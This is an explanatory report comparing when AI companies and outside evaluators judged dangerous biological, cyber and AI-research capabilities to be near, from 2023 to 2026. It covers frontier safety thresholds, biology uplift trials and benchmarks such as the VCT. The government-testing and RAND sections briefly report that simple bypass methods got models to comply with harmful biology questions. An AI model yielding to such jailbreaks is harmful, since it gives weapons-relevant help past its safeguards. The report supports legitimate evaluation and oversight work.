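# When AI developers and independent evaluators judged dangerous capabilities to be near, 2023 to 2026

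## Who makes these judgements, and how their timing can be compared

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents describing which dangerous abilities they watch for and what they will do when a model acquires one. These documents set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards, such as filters that block requests about weapons, limits on who may use the model, or tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The company tests new models against its thresholds, mostly before release, and usually announces its conclusion in a system card, a technical document released with the model. Government institutes and independent research groups test many of the same models. They sometimes report their findings at a different time from the company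 or reach a different conclusion.

METR, a non-profit group in California that measures what AI models can do on their own, first proposed policies of this kind in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one that September. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published one, and nine of those policies included capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds.

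### Thresholds for biology, hacking and AI research

In biology, the thresholds depend on who could make a weapon with the model's help. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic maintains a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for such models. The upper threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

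OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in every field, High and the more severe Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human involvement. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to actors with low or medium resources leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

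All of these definitions involve uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, but each company uses a different baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For its new weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. An experiment that gives one group a new model and the other today's internet, including older chatbots, therefore measures something somewhat different from any of the three.

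A model reaches OpenAI's High level for hacking if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. To reach the higher level, Critical, it must find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Google DeepMind has a single Critical Capability Level for hacking, again defined by additional harm at severe scale. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's current policy has no row for cyber operations, although METR still counted them among the threats covered by the version in force in late 2025. If a government test finds that a Claude model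 is a strong hacker, there is therefore no Anthropic threshold to compare the result with.

The thresholds for AI research are the hardest for an outsider to check, because they refer to what happens inside the company. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level requires fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has one level for models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and a higher one for models that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

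Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one. Because gains multiply, a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain from training computation and algorithms together would have to bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine), which is far harder to reach than twice the output per researcher.

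All of these definitions have changed. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since 2023. The company introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and in July 2026 specified that steady or slowing progress would not meet it, even if progress without AI would have been far slower. It also rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026. The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed as well. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

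In April 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium ratings from its framework and stopped covering persuasion. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the framework again, but on 1 September it was still applying the April 2025 definition of Critical for hacking. Each verdict should be read against the wording in force on its date, because two verdicts from the same company a year apart may be based on different definitions.

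All three companies make the final decision internally. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new lower tier but criticised the system for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. With slight changes, that criticism would also apply to the other two companies.

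### Ruling in and ruling out

A company can raise its safeguards because it has shown that a model has a dangerous ability, or because it can no longer show that the model lacks it. These are very different findings, though they look alike in a headline.

The difference comes from how the tests work. Testers can't ask a novice to build a real biological weapon, so they substitute virology questions, faulty laboratory protocols to correct, and harmless laboratory work. Most of these substitutes are easier than making a weapon, and a model that fails an easy one almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability. A pass is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, because making a weapon takes much more than the test measures. Stronger evidence requires a task nearly as hard as the threshold itself, and such tasks are slow and expensive to set up. As models improve, they pass the easy tests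 first. Once they score too high for a test to distinguish between them, which testers call saturation, the company can no longer rule out the dangerous ability but does not yet have enough evidence to conclude that the model has it.

A model's failure on a test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Someone with a better method may later get more from the same model, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

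A company's response to this gap depends on where it puts the burden of proof. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under that rule, doubt alone is enough to trigger safeguards. The result is a precautionary flag, meaning that the company acts as if a model had reached a threshold because it cannot rule this out. In a February 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) judged its latest model to be below the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that confidence on the point was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

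Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, which are meant to go off before a model reaches the level itself. After an alert, the company examines the model more closely and may apply safeguards, or it may conclude that the level is still distant and move the alert threshold. An alert is therefore a warning rather than a judgement that the model is dangerous. OpenAI went further. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level in hacking, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

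A precautionary flag marks the date when a company could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. The capability itself may arrive much later, or may already have existed for months if the tests were poor. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Judging whether outsiders were ahead of OpenAI or behind it requires first choosing which of these two dates to use.

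### The outside bodies

An independent evaluator here means an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its evidence, even if it depends on the developer for access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models before and after release. Much of its published work concerns hacking, including attacks on simulated computer networks. CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, is the US government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST. It does similar work and has also examined Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

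METR is best known for measuring the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR also reviews evidence from companies, sometimes including unpublished material. It is less detached than the word "independent" suggests, because it came up with the idea for the policies under which companies declare thresholds.

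Epoch AI, a research institute, mostly works with released models and public data. It runs benchmarks, collects benchmark results, tracks trends and makes forecasts. It has also examined how much the companies' published biology tests prove. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent engineered pandemics, designs biology tests and runs them on new models, sometimes for the developers before release. RAND, a large American policy research organisation, has studied whether AI helps people plan biological attacks. It also wrote the scale of security levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use when recommending how well companies should guard model weights.

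Most of these bodies report a score, a time horizon, or a difference between two groups of people, and leave the company to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. They do so partly because the threshold is the company's own promise and triggers the company's own safeguards. For thresholds on AI research, they also lack some of the relevant information. Google DeepMind says it may judge those thresholds partly from its own progress in speeding up research, which no outsider can observe without its help.

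### Dating a judgement

Every judgement has at least three dates: when the testing took place, when someone drew the conclusion, and when the public could read it. Companies seldom give all three. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, does, dating the tests to "the past few days" and the decision to the night before. However, OpenAI's account eleven days later gives 7 August as the date of the decision.

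The order of two judgements can depend on which dates are compared, as this invented case shows. A company tests a new model from 10 to 20 February, decides on 25 February that the model has reached its biology threshold, and announces this on 1 March, when it releases the model. A government institute had tested a nearly finished version from 20 January to 5 February and reached the same view on 12 February. It then spent weeks checking its figures and agreeing with the company on what was safe to publish, and released its report on 1 June. The institute published three months after the company, but it finished testing about two weeks earlier and reached its decision thirteen days earlier. If it had also sent its results to the company in February, the company's decision may have rested partly on the institute's work, in which case the two judgements would not be independent.

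Lead and lag are measured here from the company's public declaration to the date an outside body publicly reached a comparable judgement. Publication dates are the only ones nearly always available, and they are the ones that matter to people who have to act on the information. But using them favours the companies, which control the release date and see their own results first. Company procedures add to the delay. OpenAI brings in outside testers when its own results suggest that a model needs a closer look, and only "when available and feasible". When Anthropic sends a risk report for outside review, it asks for public comments within 30 days, and the report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. A reviewer who fully agrees with the report can therefore still appear to be weeks behind. Where test dates are known, they should be reported alongside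 the lag.

On this measure, an outside body is ahead if it publishes evidence that a model has the ability described in a threshold while the company still places the model below that threshold or has not yet announced a verdict. It is behind if it reaches that conclusion after the company does, or if it tests for the same ability and does not find it. The two agree if they reach the same conclusion so close together that the order is not meaningful, as when an institute's results appear in the company's own system card. When a company's flag is precautionary, an outside body can be behind and still hold exactly the same view of the model, because a body that reports only what it can demonstrate will nearly always trail a company that acts while still unsure.

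In the remaining cases, the judgements are not comparable because the outside body measured something else. A model that beats virologists on a written test has not necessarily helped a novice make a weapon, and a time horizon of many hours does not establish that AI progress has doubled in speed. Such results can still give a company good reason to reconsider its own judgement, but they cannot show that the judgement came too late.

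## Biology in 2023 and 2024: early company warnings and studies that found little effect

On 25 July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first policy with capability thresholds, its chief executive warned a US Senate subcommittee about biological weapons. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that some steps in causing harm with biology require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. He said AI models could already fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, if progress continued on the same trend and developers did not put appropriate safeguards in place.

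The forecast came from six months of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), posted the day after the hearing, describes the work. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with the company's model, using an interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that applied to ordinary users. The model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers only occasionally in most areas, but frequently in some. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker and enable some otherwise impossible tasks, and that both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

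Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish. It instead briefed US officials, private research institutes and other AI labs. Anthropic had also not yet measured uplift, and its post lists a comparison between a language model and a search engine among the experiments still to be run. Amodei pointed out that someone outside the AI companies, RAND head Jason Matheny, had raised similar worries in the Senate that March.

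### Two experiments with the internet as the baseline

Matheny's organisation then ran the missing comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, recruited researchers to play attackers in four invented scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and one about a private military company. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, and the other two each had a different chatbot as well. Over seven weeks, with at most 80 hours per person, each team planned a biological attack but did no laboratory work.

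Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the twelve plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. This limits how much good logistics can make up for unworkable biology. Scores of 9 and 1 give a viability of 3, where an ordinary average would give 5.

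Teams with only the internet scored higher on average (3.52) than teams with a chatbot (3.30). The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance variation between teams would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan scored in the range labelled satisfactory.

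Some possible reasons appear in the chat logs. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues also found a few answers they called "unfortunate", including some on plague and botulinum toxin, but these generally repeated what was already online.

RAND added three more teams with chatbots to one of the scenarios, and their scores depended heavily on who was in the team. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last of all fifteen. A team skilled at getting round chatbots' refusals came first, with a score of 5.24, mainly because its members read scientific papers carefully, according to the study. Only four experts marked that team's plan, and they did so without the group discussion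 that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) at the end of the same month. It tested 100 people: 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the other participants with GPT-4 used the standard version.

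Each participant did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from choosing an idea to releasing the agent. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote each task about a different agent, so that nobody would learn a whole recipe, and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The model did not save time or lead to more original answers. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift".

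### What a non-significant result can show

Some readers took these results as proof that chatbots gave no help. An online post about the OpenAI study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, although the study had measured a gain on most tasks and had not scored the viability of attacks. RAND's publicity also overstated its findings. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, when it had studied only the writing of plans.

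RAND's non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but also with a sizeable one. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points. With only twelve teams, that gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so the chatbots might have made plans more than a point worse or most of a point better. A true improvement of one full point would have had only about an even chance of reaching significance. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged the problem and estimated that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger.

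The same interval is decent evidence that the chatbots of summer 2023 did not turn teams like these into competent planners. Even if chatbots had raised the average plan's score by 0.8 points, it would have been about 4.3, which still means multiple flaws on RAND's scale. The experiment provides weak evidence on whether the chatbots helped a little.

OpenAI's result came closer to statistical significance. The company made many comparisons, which raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. It applied the usual correction, dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures on five tasks in two groups would make 50 comparisons, lowering the ordinary threshold of 0.05 to 0.001. According to a footnote in the study, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. The correction guards against false alarms,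 but in a test meant to give early warning, missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, as OpenAI itself argued. The company also admitted that it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. Without that figure, even a study of thousands of people could not show whether a danger threshold had been crossed.

Another reason not to read the experiments as refuting Anthropic is that Amodei's forecast was about models without safeguards, while RAND's teams used models that often refused to help. The teams' scores therefore reflect the safeguards as well as the models' knowledge. In OpenAI's study, the experts gained more, and they had the version that did not refuse. Refusals may have hidden some of the model's usefulness, but the experts also knew more biology and asked more detailed questions, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

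### Government tests in 2024

The UK AISI instead measured what the models knew. In April 2024 it tested five publicly available models, which it identified only by colour, and it reported the results on 20 May in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). The models answered more than 600 unpublished questions on basic and advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the automation of laboratory work. Some questions imitated a novice's and contained misconceptions that the model had to notice, while others imitated an expert's questions on niche topics. The models wrote out their answers, so they could not succeed by eliminating wrong options. The human experts, who had doctorates or relevant work experience, could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question.

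Most of the models did about as well as the experts. One was slightly weaker, and another gave incomplete answers more often. The model called Purple beat the experts at proposing experimental approaches in advanced biology. Some models used functions that did not exist when asked to write code for laboratory robots. The human baseline was limited because only two or three experts answered each question in most areas. The automated grader agreed only moderately with human graders on which answers deserved partial credit, but it almost never marked a wrong answer as correct.

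In the same exercise, AISI tried simple methods of bypassing the safeguards of four of the models. With five attempts per question, all four complied at least once with almost every harmful question. The refusals that had slowed the teams in the RAND study were therefore a weak barrier to anyone with a working method. AISI described its biology questions as a test of knowledge retrieval and did not claim that the models could help someone make a weapon. It said it was starting controlled trials with people to measure uplift.

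UK AISI later reported that a model it tested first surpassed biology PhD holders on AISI's own set of biology questions in 2024. RAND and OpenAI had each tested models at a single point in time, which cannot reveal a trend, whereas AISI could ask successive generations of models the same kind of question.

Late in 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), jointly tested two models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes gave each company their findings before release and published them afterwards, four weeks later for Sonnet and two weeks later for o1. The published biology findings came only from US AISI. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that the UK institute was withholding its biology findings, and the UK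 institute also withheld them for o1.

US AISI compared the models with PhD-level experts on five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol or planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly weaker than the experts on protocols, DNA cloning and reading scientific figures, and about equal to them on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only with access to sequence-analysis software (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Earlier tests had often left out such tools and would have missed this result.

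The o1 model performed about as well as the best earlier models. It seemed weaker than the experts on four of the five sets, including sequences, and similar to them on tables. On the cloning questions, however, it matched the experts when US AISI ran it 20 times and took its most frequent answer. Its scores generally fell when the testers removed the answer options from some of the sequence questions, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had raised them. The version they tested also had trouble using software tools, which may have lowered its scores. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that, without data from people working in laboratories, US AISI remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk.

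The companies' verdicts from these months were milder than their later ones. Anthropic kept both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at AI Safety Level 2, one step below ASL-3. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats in August 2024, then rated an early version of o1 Medium in September and the full o1 Medium in December. Medium, a level OpenAI has since abolished, meant in this case that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. US AISI found little difference between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, but the two companies' verdicts are compatible because OpenAI's Medium level concerned help for experts, while Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold concerned help for people with only basic technical training.

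OpenAI made a stronger claim about o1 than its outside testers did. It said in September 2024 that the model could help an expert, whereas US AISI would not say in December what the model's test scores meant for risk. UK AISI had reported in May that some models had expert-level knowledge, but this was a different judgement from OpenAI's, because a model can have that knowledge without being useful to an expert.

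### The sceptical case, and who was right

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence on two routes to harm: language models that give people information and help them plan, and specialised AI tools that help design new biological material. In their view, most research on both was immature, speculative, or not open enough about its methods, and the available studies suggested that current systems posed no immediate risk. They asked for a clear account of how AI would lead to harm, and for tests that match it.

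The experiments give this position some support. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were already easy to find online, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. RAND counted only 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. If attackers don't lack information, a model that gives them more of it changes little. The argument is weaker for a model that can supply some of the missing expertise, for example by working out why an experiment failed. The LAB-Bench questions on protocols were an early and crude attempt to measure that ability.

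The usual reply to the sceptics is that finding no effect in early models is weak evidence about later ones. Mouton and colleagues made this point about their own 2024 RAND study. They had not measured how far attack planning was beyond the models' abilities, so the gap could have been small or very large. Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. A null result from 2023 cannot settle the question for 2025, but this is not itself evidence of danger, and someone who relies on the reply alone could dismiss every reassuring result as out of date. Peppin and colleagues called for better ways of studying what future models might do.

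Those who warned about the risk and those who doubted it disagreed less about the models of 2023 than headlines suggested. Anthropic thought the models' effects were probably small, OpenAI measured a mild gain that could have been due to chance, and RAND found no gain, though the models it tested often refused to help. The sceptics were right that nobody had shown a substantial increase in risk. RAND's stronger claim, that attack planning was beyond the models' abilities, is consistent with the poor plans its teams produced, but twelve teams are too few to establish it.

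Anthropic recognized early where model capabilities were heading, as did Matheny, who had spoken four months before. By the spring of 2024, AISI was finding expert-level knowledge in several public models, and within the year US AISI found one that beat experts at a practical task when given the right software. Both results are early signs one would expect if the forecast was sound, though neither shows that a novice could build a weapon. The forecast's timing is harder to judge because Amodei's two to three years applied to models without safeguards. Companies added safeguards as their models improved, so the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong. Anthropic flagged the risk as a precaution in May 2025, two months before the period he had forecast began, but this does not independently confirm its chief executive's forecast.

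## Biology in 2025: companies raise precautionary flags and outsiders examine the evidence

By the end of 2024, the British and American government institutes had found that language models knew as much biology as many experts. In April 2025, SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which tests the practical skill needed to make experiments work, beyond knowledge of the facts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all ran versions of it on their models. By 1 August, each company had put stronger safeguards on a new model because it was no longer sure that the model fell below the company's biology threshold.

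### A test of unwritten laboratory knowledge

A VCT question describes a problem in a virology experiment, often with an image, and lists several statements about it, such as possible factors for the researcher to change. In the hardest version, test-takers get credit only if they choose every correct statement and no incorrect one. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions. They looked for practical problems whose answers a web search would not turn up, and they left out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later AI model, puts the full test at 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

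The questions test what biologists call tacit knowledge, the practical details that published protocols leave out, such as what healthy cells look like under the microscope or which steps need extra care. Researchers usually learn these things from colleagues and from their own failed experiments. If novices who have read all the papers are held back by a lack of this knowledge, a model that can supply it removes a barrier that internet access alone does not.

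In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI compared the VCT with the two other biology tests that developers used most, and judged the VCT substantially more informative about real-world danger. Part of LAB-Bench, the test that US AISI had used in 2024, tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The multiple-choice questions in the other test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz.

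Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, the highest result when Ho and Berg wrote in June. It outscored 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their individual specialities.

These percentages are low partly because the marking is all-or-nothing. Suppose every question had five statements, and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The virologist would get all five right about 22% of the time (0.74 to the fifth power). A model that judged 85% of the statements correctly would score about 44%. In this hypothetical case, a gain of 11 percentage points per statement doubles the score, so o3's result does not mean that it had twice a specialist's knowledge.

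*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, by SecureBio's Bryce Cai, reported that the older GPT-4o had already matched the median virologist in the virologist's own narrow field. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats in August 2024. Either OpenAI noticed the danger late, or matching a virologist on the VCT is far from helping a novice make a weapon. The second possibility is plausible because, as Cai pointed out, the test covers only single exchanges, whereas a novice in a laboratory would need help repeatedly.

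A different test supports the same conclusion. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), two models did better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6%, while the experts scored 38.4%. Neither company had placed its model above its biology threshold.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each used its own version of SecureBio's questions. Anthropic used the multi-select format and the 22.1% expert average. Google DeepMind reported results on a single-choice version, in which only one answer is correct. In July, OpenAI used 350 unpublished questions with an average human score of 40%. A month later, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its own models, gave an expert average of 22% on multi-select questions.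 The gap probably comes from the format, since simpler formats produce higher scores.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never applied to a model before. It said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy allowed it to apply stricter safeguards than it was sure were needed, and to relax them if further tests put the model below the threshold. The company had prepared for this. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but Anthropic saw an increasing risk that its next models would.

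The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations as they happen and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers sometimes interfere with legitimate questions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights.

In the system card, Anthropic relied mostly on tests that could rule the danger out but not confirm it. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold usually requires an experiment with people, and the company had run one on planning biological attacks. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

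The internet-only group scored 25% on average. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each group's score by the internet-only group's and reported an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Under the limits it had set, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

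Opus 4 was therefore below the lower limit, and the trial by itself gave no reason for ASL-3, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule the danger out. The data support that decision, because a trial of this size cannot distinguish Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 from the limit of 2.8. With a baseline of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's score, and Anthropic gave both averages with a margin of ±13 points. If that margin is the standard deviation among nine participants, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a standard error, the interval is much wider.

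Ho and Berg noticed that the upper limit was out of reach if a perfect plan scores 100%, because five times 25% is 125%. The largest possible uplift would then be 4 (100 divided by 25), so even a group that wrote flawless plans with Claude's help would have stayed below the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The trial could have shown that Opus 4 fell short of that level of risk, or been inconclusive, but it could not have shown that the model was dangerous.

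Anthropic also expressed the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but reaching it would still have required a score above 100%. If raw uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores, the Claude group would have needed 105%. Ho and Berg suggested dividing that difference by the Claude group's score instead. By this formula, a fivefold uplift equals a raw uplift of (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, so the two forms of the limit agree, but the required score is still 125%. Opus 4's raw uplift by the same formula was about 0.6.

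The limits would make sense if the grading scale went above 100%, which Ho and Berg allowed for because Anthropic had not published the range. They may also come from a different calculation, since Anthropic derived them from an analysis of the threat and then adopted a similar limit for the written trial, which it considered a much weaker stand-in for a real attack. A novice's chance of making a real weapon without help is presumably far below 25%, so it could easily increase fivefold. On a written test, the ratio between the two groups' scores depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had scored 10%, a Claude group scoring 50% would have reached the upper limit despite doing worse than the actual Opus 4 group.

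The other results were mixed:

| Test of Claude Opus 4 | Result | Anthropic's bar for concern |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | 83% | Above 80% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | 72% | Above 80% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level or better on three | All four |
| Designing virus DNA that evades the checks of DNA suppliers | Could assemble the DNA or evade the checks, but not both | Both, for at least one virus |

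Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models for three days. They judged that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the planning trial, every participant, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical mistake.

Some outside commentators thought that thresholds like these were too high. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argued that companies were starting to set thresholds that real virologists, who have the skills to cause significant harm, would fail to reach. For example, a model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on about half of Anthropic's weapons questions. Opus 4 did this, and Anthropic classed the result as well below the level of concern. The company also considered the scores unreliable because people had graded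 the answers by hand.

Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 on the basis of largely the same tests it used for Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored lower than Opus 4 on both long virology tasks and gave people less help with their plans. These results weaken another objection, that "we cannot rule it out" may reflect the tests more than the model, since a company with poor tests can never rule anything out. The tests could distinguish the two models, although they could not establish how dangerous either would be in practice.

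In September Anthropic defended its decision in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It presented the planning trial as an update to RAND's 2023 experiment, in which chatbots had brought no significant gain, and attributed the change to better models. Better models probably explain part of it, but Anthropic's participants also used a version of Claude without safeguards, while RAND's teams had to work around refusals. Comparing the two experiments cannot show how much each factor contributed. Anthropic also disclosed that a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people had found no uplift.

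### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

In a review published on 13 June, a few weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg found large differences in what eight developers had disclosed about biological risk. Anthropic had described ten evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI had described four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 2.5 Pro was less comprehensive, and Meta had mentioned tests of Llama 4 but given hardly any detail. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk.

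They also found that automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can read samples of these questions and use the scores to compare models. But models had gone from scoring mostly below expert level in early 2023 to near-perfect scores on most of the public tests, so those tests could no longer rule out the danger.

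Ho and Berg considered the VCT an exception. Anthropic had called it saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best model still got more than half the questions wrong. Later scores support their view. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, lists 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Anthropic could no longer use the VCT to show that a model was worse than an expert, as it had before, but the test could still distinguish between models.

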